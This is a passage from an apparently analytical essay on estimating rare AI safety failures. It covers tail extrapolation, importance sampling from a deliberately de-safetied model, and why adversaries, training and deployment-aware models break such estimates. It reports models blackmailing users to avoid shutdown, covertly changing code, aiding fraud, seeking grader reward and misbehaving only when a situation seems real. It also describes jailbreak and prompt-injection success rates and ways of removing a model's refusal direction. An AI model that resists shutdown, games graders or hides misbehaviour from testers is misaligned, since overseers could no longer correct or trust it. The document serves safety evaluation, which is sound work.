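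Oversampling also makes the grader's mistakes easier to handle. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will produce about ten false flags in a sample of 10,000, whether the sample is uniform or drawn from the risky stratum. Nearly all the flags in the uniform sample will be false, but about half of the roughly twenty flags in the risky sample will be real, and a person can check all of them in an afternoon.

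However, the method requires the model to fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) warns that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. The risk is small when the failure is a rude reply in a closed test, but much greater when an agent might attack a real server because its test environment is misconfigured.

### Extrapolating from near misses

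Even a test without a single failure contains information if the model came closer to failing on some requests than on others. Jones and colleagues use this to forecast the worst requests in a large deployment from a small test. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test request and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with *p*. It is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million and 0.37 for a probability of 50%.

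Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. The forecast depends on how S shrinks as ψ grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, for which:

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

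The constants μ and β set the location and spread. When ψ is large, the inner term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β = aψ + b

The scores themselves needn't follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as the highest score in a large batch does. The score that one request in *n* exceeds has S = 1/n, so:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

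pₙ = exp(−e^(−ψₙ))

Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. (Their paper prints the formula for ψₙ with the sign of *b* reversed, which would spoil the forecast of anyone who copied it.)

The line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test the top 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast applies that factor again for each further tenfold increase in *n*.

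| How rare the request is | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% (forecast) |

A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 requests could thus forecast that the worst of 100,000 requests would get a bad reply about once in 60 tries. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements, though. Halving the second measurement would lower the forecast to 0.6%, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9%.

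Developers can also use the line to estimate what share of requests have a probability of a bad reply above some dangerous threshold. In this example, about one request in 2.4 billion would get a bad reply more than half the time. They can also estimate the chance of at least one bad reply in a whole deployment by using the test results and the fitted line to simulate a probability for each request.

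### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each topic. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing a harmful fact, which they could calculate without sampling replies. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

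They compared the results with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecasts for the most dangerous requests depend mostly on ordinary ones. The table gives average errors as factors, converted from the published powers of ten.

| | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Error for the highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
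| Error for the share of requests above a threshold, from 1,000 test requests | 6 | 11,000 |
| Error for the chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test requests | 20 | 330 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was still a factor of 50, because a few of the forecasts were extremely bad. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of more than 2,000. Increasing the test from 100 requests to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by a factor of about five but barely improved the log-normal method.

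The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of harm, because a model can word the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, sampling at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each request and checking each one for a key term. The average error was a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst request in deployment would be as bad as the worst in the test. This task was easier, because the larger sets had at most 10,000 requests and many of the probabilities were high enough to measure with 100 replies.

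They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as resisting a shutdown, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 1.15 on average, compared with 1.3 for the log-normal method. But the questions were multiple-choice, so the forecasts may not apply to what the model does in real work.

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because the researchers needed enough requests to check their estimates. A developer who tests 1,000 requests and deploys to a billion would have to extrapolate by six. Jones and colleagues think the method should extend that far, but they have no data at that scale.

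### When the line bends

The forecast assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Most safety sets don't meet this condition because their cases were chosen to be difficult. A developer can partly fix this by treating the set as a sample of one type of request, such as hostile requests. If 1% of traffic is hostile, ten million deployment requests contain 100,000 hostile ones, so the developer should read the fitted line at 100,000. The test requests must still be typical of hostile requests. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt their requests to the model's replies.

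Schwarzer and Niekum examined why the forecasts go wrong even when both sets come from the same distribution. One cause is chance, since the line depends on only ten scores. They show that the usual way of placing these scores on the line tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues got more overestimates than underestimates. The true relationship may also be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

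The most dangerous error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of request that the test lacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a trick that gets a bad reply half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no such request, so the line would usually reflect only the other requests. A million deployment requests would include about 100 that use the trick, causing about 50 failures. The forecast in the worked example for the worst request in a million was 6.5%, but with these requests in deployment the true figure would be at least 50%.

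Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose for its large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a probability about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others. This is worrying because the extrapolation was less than tenfold.

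A developer can't fix this by raising every forecast. In a separate analysis of a similar score for one model, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. They also prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. In their proof, a new kind of request makes up two in every *N* deployment requests, which is too few to change the overall distribution noticeably but enough to determine the worst result among *N* requests.

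The researchers propose fine-tuning the model so that the straight-line forecast fits it better. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model leak less. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. A developer using this approach would therefore need a separate test that was not used in training.

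An easier precaution is to test the forecast on the evaluation set itself. With 10,000 requests, a developer can fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the highest score among the other 9,000, and repeat this many times. If the forecasts are consistently too low, the line isn't safe to extend further. If they are accurate, the developer has ruled out a serious bend in the line over that range, but a kind of request missing from all 10,000 could still make the forecast wrong.

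Extrapolation makes most sense when the developer has a representative sample of requests, has seen no failures, and mainly wants to know whether failures are likely at a larger scale. It also suits failures that would be dangerous to produce on purpose, because the developer can sometimes calculate the probability of a bad reply without generating one.

### Sampling from a less safe version

The extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for every test request, and measuring a small one is expensive. If a request gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, even 10,000 replies may contain none. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost through *importance sampling*. They sample replies from a version of the model that they have deliberately made less safe, then correct for how much likelier each reply was under that version:

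estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Here *c* is the request and xᵢ is one of *k* replies from the less safe version. The grader sets h(xᵢ) to 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The original model would give reply xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ | c), and the less safe version with probability q(xᵢ | c). The ratio *p*/*q* is the *importance weight*. A reply is drawn with probability *q* and weighted by *p*/*q*, so on average it contributes *p*, as it would in a sample from the original model.

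Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, and the less safe version does so half the time. In 500 replies, the original would produce 0.05 harmful replies on average, and the less safe version about 250. If each of those 250 was 5,000 times as likely under the less safe version as under the original, each gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original is then (250/500) × (1/5,000), or one in 10,000.

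Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by comparing the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less. Removing more of it produces more harmful replies, but the replies also become less like the original model's, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes noisier. The researchers limit this by blending the two versions' word probabilities and by letting the less safe version write only the start of a reply. The original model writes the rest, which changes both probabilities in the ratio by the same factor, so the weight depends only on the opening. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

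On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers put the overall saving at a factor of 10 to 20 and say that 500 replies are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating flattery and made-up facts in replies to harmless requests, and it helped most there when the behaviour was rare. In a test of 1,000 requests, using 500 replies per request instead of 10,000 would reduce the number of replies to grade from ten million to 500,000.

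These checks are convincing only for probabilities that 10,000 ordinary replies can measure. If ten of those replies are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate is as wide as 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful ordinary replies, so the comparison excludes the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. For one request, they estimate that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply five times in a trillion. Nobody can check that estimate by sampling, and it would be unwise to rely on it.

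The estimate can also be wrong if the less safe version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original gives two kinds of harmful reply, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The less safe version gives the first kind half the time and the second with a probability of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the less safe version has a 95% chance of missing the second kind, in which case the estimate will be about half the true value. If the second kind does appear, its weight is so large that the estimate will be about ten times too high. A developer should therefore check the individual weights as well as the total, and distrust an estimate that depends on one or two replies, although this check won't detect the more likely error, in which the second kind never appears.

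The grader's false alarms also matter. The method estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's replies, and when a failure is rare, most of those flags could be false.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) to build the less safe version, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights. Angell and colleagues tested fairly small models that answer single messages without first reasoning at length. They explain how to extend the formula to reasoning models and to longer conversations, where a second model would have to simulate the user, but they haven't tried either.

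### Splitting promising replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require building a less safe version of the model. The original model writes many replies at once, and the method pauses them at intervals and copies those that seem, from the model's internal activations, to be heading towards a failure.

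Suppose the model has started 100 replies, each with a weight of 1%. After the first few words, 95 look like refusals and 5 look like compliance. The program draws 50 replies at random from each group, with repeats, and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Each of the 50 refusals now has a weight of 1.9%, and each of the 50 compliant replies 0.1%. If four of the compliant replies turn out to be harmful and no others do, the estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.4%.

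A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but leaves it right on average. The 50 compliant replies share at most five openings, so they carry less information than 50 separate replies would. A developer who changes the definition of a failure can regrade the same replies. This is an advantage over importance sampling, because a less safe version of the model built to produce the old kind of failure might hardly ever produce the new one.

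*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts other sampling methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured how readable a small model's stories were, so they don't show how well those methods would find safety failures.

### Requests that nobody has sampled

Even an accurate elicitation probability for one request is a poor predictor of the probability for a similar request. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%.

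The highest of 25 estimates will be high partly by chance, so the researchers checked the worst rewordings by sampling 100 ordinary replies to each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually test many wordings with a few hundred replies each rather than one wording with a million.

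Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk from new requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is at most τ, then:

chance that at least one of n requests exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n

They estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests, and the formula predicted the results for the other 70% well. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the 309 original requests probably had rewordings in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new requests. The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest probability in the test, however large *n* is. To get nonzero estimates above that probability, a developer would have to combine these estimates with the Gumbel-tail line, as Angell and colleagues suggest.

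Other researchers estimate the probability of rare requests by searching for them in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive replies. The program keeps the prompts with the worst results, alters them to make new prompts with results at least as bad, and repeats this until it reaches the chosen severity. If it keeps the worst tenth at each of three stages, and a fifth of the final prompts reach that severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

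This search needs only the model's replies. Eshra and colleagues used it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten models with public weights, with as few as 200 prompts. But it also needs failures that come in degrees, such as replies that can be slightly or far too long. If a model either reveals a secret or doesn't, its replies can't guide the search until the first failure.

The search also needs a precise rule for how likely each prompt is. Eshra and colleagues use random numbers to generate strings of tokens (words and word fragments), few of which a user would be likely to type. They say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how common a failure is in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses random inputs, and estimates how often they make one particular token the model's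 top choice. To get a deployment rate from either method, a developer would need a similarly precise rule for the requests that users send, including kinds that no user has sent yet.

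## Why adversarial selection breaks the clinical analogy

The requests attackers will send are the hardest to write a rule for, because attackers send whatever works. The methods developers can borrow from medicine don't account for this.

The analogy with medicine is close when a model serves ordinary users. A doctor with a few hundred selected patients and a developer with a few hundred selected prompts both want to predict what will happen in a much larger group. Both have to allow for spectrum bias, and both can reweight their results and check them on cases from elsewhere. If unrepresentative test cases were the developer's only problem, medical statistics would mostly solve it.

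These methods all assume that deployment cases arise independently of the safeguard's weaknesses. A tumour doesn't become more common because a scanner tends to miss it. Let q(x) be the share of traffic that consists of request x, and let p(x) be its elicitation probability. The failure rate is then:

R = Σ q(x) × p(x)

A developer can estimate q from past traffic and p from tests, as long as q doesn't depend on p. But people who want a failure will send more of the requests that produce one. If each hostile request becomes more common in proportion to how often it succeeds, the failure rate among hostile requests becomes:

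R′ = Σ q(x) × p(x)² / Σ q(x) × p(x)

Suppose 1% of hostile requests work half the time and the rest never work. Then R is 0.5% but R′ is 50%, although the model and the test are the same.

*Adversarial selection* is any process that searches for or leaves behind the cases where safeguards fail. Attackers search for these cases deliberately. Developers leave them behind when they train away the failures their tests can find and release the version that passes. A model with aims of its own might also leave them behind by misbehaving only where nobody is testing it.

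### Difficult test cases and failures found by search

A score on deliberately difficult prompts overstates the failure rate in ordinary use, but the tester knows the direction of the error. When an attacker searches for failures after release, the score understates the failure rate among hostile requests. Reweighting can't correct this, because attackers may not have written those requests yet.

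A single set of cases can overestimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use and still underestimate what an adversary could provoke. In experiments Anthropic reported in 2025, models in staged scenarios blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger stressing that the finding came from stress-testing and didn't represent normal usage. The blackmail rate in those scenarios would be far too high as a forecast for office work, but it also sets no upper limit on what someone could provoke by spending a week rewriting the scenario.

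### Attackers retry and adapt

Suppose hostile requests make up 1% of traffic, one in a hundred of them succeeds, and nothing else fails. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 requests contains at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 9.5%

The tester will therefore probably see nothing wrong. An attacker, however, sends only hostile requests. If his tries are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is:

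1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 = 87%

Both results describe the same model with the same failure rate. The table gives the attacker's chance of at least one success for other rates and numbers of tries.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 200 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

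To limit an attacker's chance of success to 5% over 200 tries, the developer would need to keep the attacker's success rate per try below about 1 in 3,900. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 11,700 independent hostile cases with no failures.

The relevant number of tries may also be much larger than one person could make. If 500 people make 200 tries each and share what they learn, they make 100,000 tries in total. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per try, at least one person will almost certainly succeed, and the others can then copy the request.

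These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which exaggerates how much an attacker gains by repeating the same attack. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used prompt injection to try to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and allowing 25 attempts raised this to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would have succeeded almost every time. Some attacks evidently work often and others hardly ever, and repeating an attack that hardly ever works gains little.

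Attackers who adapt to a model can succeed much more often than those who reuse existing attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for. This version resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, so a fixed test would have recorded a clear improvement in safety and missed its weakness to the new ones.

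That model is now old, but newer ones have also failed when attackers made enough attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

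Attacks that beat the more robust models in the contest were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. The developer of a weaker model should therefore count searches for attacks on other companies' models as part of the effort against its own. The contestants also tried to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply. Users who see nothing wrong won't complain, so a developer who estimates attacks' success rate from complaints will miss the best-hidden successes.

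### Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Many safety sets grade a model's reply to a single message, so they leave out how an attacker responds to a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared such single-turn tests with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt to the model's replies. The study tested 15 models from five companies, using 2,006 single messages and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks per model. Both authors work for Cisco, which sells networking and security products. The table shows the success rates for eight of the models.

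| Model | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The models' ranking depends on the kind of attack. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite came twelfth of the 15 on single-turn attacks but first on multi-turn ones. Someone choosing between it and Gemini 3 Pro on single-turn scores would have picked the model that did far worse on multi-turn attacks.

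According to SC Media, a computer security publication, Amazon's three models were the only ones that did better against multi-turn attacks than single-turn ones. This is odd because an attacker with several turns can always open with the best single message, so extra turns shouldn't make a sensible attacker less successful. The two sets of attacks therefore probably differed in other ways, such as their subjects or opening messages, which may also explain part of the increase for the other 12 models. The comparison is good evidence that single-turn scores don't predict multi-turn ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attackers adapting.

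Small differences in the multi-turn scores mean little. The 466 attacks on each model came from about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation may well have related results. Depending on how closely related those results are, the 95% margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 is between 3 and 6 percentage points. Seven models scored between 11% and 16%, which is too close for a reliable ranking, but the gap between them and Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be due to chance.

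Average success rates also understate what an informed attacker can do. Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, whose success rates across all the models ranged only from 20% to 30%. But within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. An attacker can use whichever strategy works best against a particular model. If four strategies each succeeded 5% of the time against a model and a fifth succeeded 40% of the time, the average would be 12%, but an attacker who had discovered the fifth would succeed 40% of the time.

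Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate by 45 points but its single-turn rate by only 10, so a forecast about attacks should specify the settings as well as the model.

These percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in deployment, because Conley and Chang chose the prompts partly for their high success rates and tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add. They warn against treating the results as real-world prevalence. In its summary, Cisco concludes that companies need protection outside the model and says the findings can inform products such as its Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest is a good reason to want someone else to replicate the results. But CAISI, which has no such product to sell, also found in its tests that models can resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to adapted ones.

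### Training and release select the remaining failures

Developers shape and select the model they release, so it isn't a random draw from the models they could have made. They may test many versions during training, use the results to decide what to fix, and release a version that passes nearly everything. That version will then have good scores whether it behaves well everywhere or has learned little more than the right responses to the tested cases.

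Luck can account for some of the improvement. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each on a separate random set of 200 cases. The best of the ten will have a measured failure rate of about 2.8% on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the model's expected failure rate on new cases will still be 5%. The effect is smaller when the versions come from a single training run and answer the same questions, because they tend to fail on the same ones.

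Training against known failures can make the tests much less informative. Imagine a model with 100 equally common and equally serious kinds of failure, of which the tests can detect 60. Training removes 57 of those 60 and has no effect on the rest. The model is now much safer, with 43 kinds of failure instead of 100. But the tests can detect only 3 of the 43, so their sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 7%. If the tests originally detect a share *s* of failures, and training removes a share *t* of the detected ones, the sensitivity afterwards is:

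s(1 − t) / (s(1 − t) + 1 − s)

A correction based on earlier models would greatly underestimate the failures here. Before training, there were 100/60, or about 1.7, times as many kinds of failure as were detected. Applying the same ratio after training would forecast 5 kinds of failure when there are 43.

The example may be too pessimistic, since developers hope that training on known failures will also prevent similar ones. If this training removed half of the 40 undetected kinds of failure, 23 kinds would remain in total, and the tests would still detect only 13% of them.

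In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But when they searched new simulated workplaces, they found four other kinds of failure in models from across the industry, including covert changes to code and help with fraud. The study doesn't show that training against blackmail accounts for these failures, since they might have been just as common without it. It does show that progress on the old tests didn't rule out finding failures in a new search.

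Some models showed no failures in a particular scenario, but Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario only 20 times per model. A model with a true failure rate of 14% would have a 5% chance of passing all 20 runs.

Training may also teach a model to satisfy graders rather than to behave well. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer rewards a model for actions that a grader scores highly. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a July 2026 paper found that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases *reward-seeking*, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. Apollo also says that visible misbehaviour is becoming less common in frontier models. If reward-seeking explains part of that decline, test scores will improve more than behaviour does in situations that no grader covers.

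Developers can avoid training on the test cases themselves, rely less on any test that has guided training, and use testers who adapt to the model instead of working through a fixed list. A model can't have memorised the answers to questions that a tester makes up on the spot. These measures help, but they only postpone the problem, because if a developer keeps training until its best testers find nothing serious, the remaining failures will be the ones those testers can't find.

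### A model that chooses when to misbehave

A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer didn't intend, might behave well in tests and misbehave in deployment, but it would need some way to tell the two apart. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* describes a difference that testers can't simply remove, which it calls the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. Testers limit the harm a model can do because a test has to be safe, but a useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world, including some power to cause harm.

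More realistic tests, such as those that copy a company's files and messages, can make the shift from testing to deployment harder for a model to notice. But testers can't give an untrusted model control of real bank accounts to see what it does. They also can't directly measure whether the model would notice the shift, because that would require deploying it before they know it is safe.

A model doesn't need to recognise tests to behave differently in deployment. *Deployment Awareness* argues that it could behave as intended by default and misbehave only when confident that a situation is real. Such a model could mistake most real conversations for tests and still get through every evaluation. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* suggests that the model could estimate how much effort a tester would need to fake its situation, and whether any likely tester would make that effort.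 A short email takes almost no effort to fake, but ten years of company records and hundreds of employees who answer messages would take a great deal.

Suppose one deployment in ten million is unmistakably real and gives the model an opportunity to do serious harm. A billion deployments would include about 100 of these, but a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of including one. Even if testers found one, they couldn't safely recreate it.

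The essay on the safe-to-dangerous shift proposes a partial check for models no more capable than human experts. People, assisted by language models, would work in both a test environment and one where their actions have real consequences, and try to tell which is which. The developer would also train a classifier on records of their work to tell the two apart. If neither the people nor the classifier succeeded, the model probably couldn't either. The check would be expensive, and the essay acknowledges that a model might be better than people at deciding where to look for clues. A commenter also objected that a model needs only one opportunity, so the check would have to cover the most recognisable of perhaps a billion deployments, which no feasible number of tests can do.

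If a model really can't tell a test from deployment, it should misbehave about equally often in both. The usual estimates then apply again, though rare failures remain hard to measure.

There are good reasons to doubt that current models behave like this. According to Apollo Research, to do so a model would need to have goals its developer didn't intend, pursue them consistently across many situations, and know a lot about its own situation. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that the models they tested lacked the necessary abilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 would, on their own initiative, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an outside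 evaluation organisation, reviewed the report.

Arguments based on what models can't do become weaker as models improve. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a short training run for which researchers had removed all examples that showed awareness of being tested. The model's awareness of tests still increased during the run.

A deceptive model would also have had to avoid mistakes throughout its training, including when it was less capable, so a developer that tests many early versions has many chances to catch a mistake. This argument is strong if the model pursues a stable goal from early on. But the essay on the safe-to-dangerous shift considers another possibility, that a language model is more like a simulator of characters. Such a model might adopt a misaligned character during deployment after giving no warning in training.

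Researchers can measure how well an audit detects misaligned models by training some and hiding them among harmless ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor tested all five, using about 700 starting scenarios. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly.

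The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging thousands of results hid them. The researcher found them by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. To catch rare, serious failures, a developer should therefore look at the worst cases as well as the average.

Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging, but a method that detects only 37% of saboteurs would do so one time in twenty. Treutlein and colleagues also say they tested only overt sabotage, so their result doesn't give a detection rate for models that hide their goals, just as a blood test's results for advanced cancer don't give its sensitivity for early cancer. Concealment makes the problem worse than in medicine, because a model can change its behaviour in response to being tested, which a tumour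 can't do.

### Selection in medicine, and failures without an adversary

Medicine has adversarial selection too. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In principle, a diagnostic test can have the same effect when a health programme treats everyone who tests positive. For example, a test might detect a parasite protein that is present in 99% of infections at first. If treatment halved the number of these infections each year while the others stayed constant, the test would detect only 44% of infections after seven years. Hospitals can also game targets. A hospital can lower its death rate after surgery by turning away the sickest patients, much as a developer can improve a safety score without making its model safer.

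The clinical analogy fails for methods that assume a stable population, such as reweighting and augmentation, but other parts of medicine are still a useful comparison. Doctors can't track antibiotic resistance by reweighting old samples, so they have to collect new ones and change the treatment when it stops working. AI developers could do the same, but they would have to work much faster, because an attacker can read a refusal and write a better request within a minute, while bacteria depend on random mutations.

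Many AI failures also involve no adversary. Nobody was trying to cause calculator hacking, and a tenant who asks about her lease isn't hoping for a false answer. The existence of attackers is no reason to abandon clinical methods for these failures. Selection by training still matters, because the dishonest replies most likely to survive it are those the developer's graders miss.

Ordinary users can also search for failures without meaning to. Someone who wants to hear that he is right may reword his question until the assistant agrees, so a failure rate per reply would understate how often people get false reassurance.

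### Which estimates survive, and what helps

The table shows what a developer can still estimate under each kind of selection.

| Who selects the failures | Estimate that can survive | Estimate that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The share of harmful goals that testers achieve with a stated amount of effort | A failure rate for hostile traffic from a fixed set of attacks |
| Developers | The failure rate on fresh cases that had no influence on training or release | The failure rate on cases that did, or a correction based on earlier models |
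| A misaligned model | The rate of failures that the model has no reason or ability to hide | Any claim that hidden misbehaviour is absent or rare |

Developers who publish an attack success rate should also state how much effort the attackers could put in. For example, a developer might report that five experienced testers spent 40 hours each, could revise their requests after every refusal, and achieved 10 of 50 harmful goals. The 95% interval for the share of such goals they could achieve is about 10% to 34%. This is a forecast for attackers with similar skill and time. If the testers were still making progress in their last few hours, attackers with more time would probably achieve more.

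A stated budget also lets a developer estimate how much other safeguards help. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and the developer blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests. An attacker with 200 tries would have an 87% chance of success, but blocking limits him to 20 tries per account, which lowers his chance to 18% if he has only one. Ten accounts would give him 200 tries again, so the estimate depends on how easily he can open new ones.

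Testers can also use their resources badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse works only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. A developer can help evaluators by giving them a version of the model without safety training or by letting them train it further. Attackers gain the same advantages if the model's weights are public or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government.

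Fresh held-out cases are the best remedy for selection by training and release. The developer should set them aside before training and use them only once, after choosing the version to release. If the results lead to more training, those cases have influenced the model, and the developer needs new ones for the next version. But if the people who wrote the original cases also write the fresh ones, both sets may miss the same kinds of failure.

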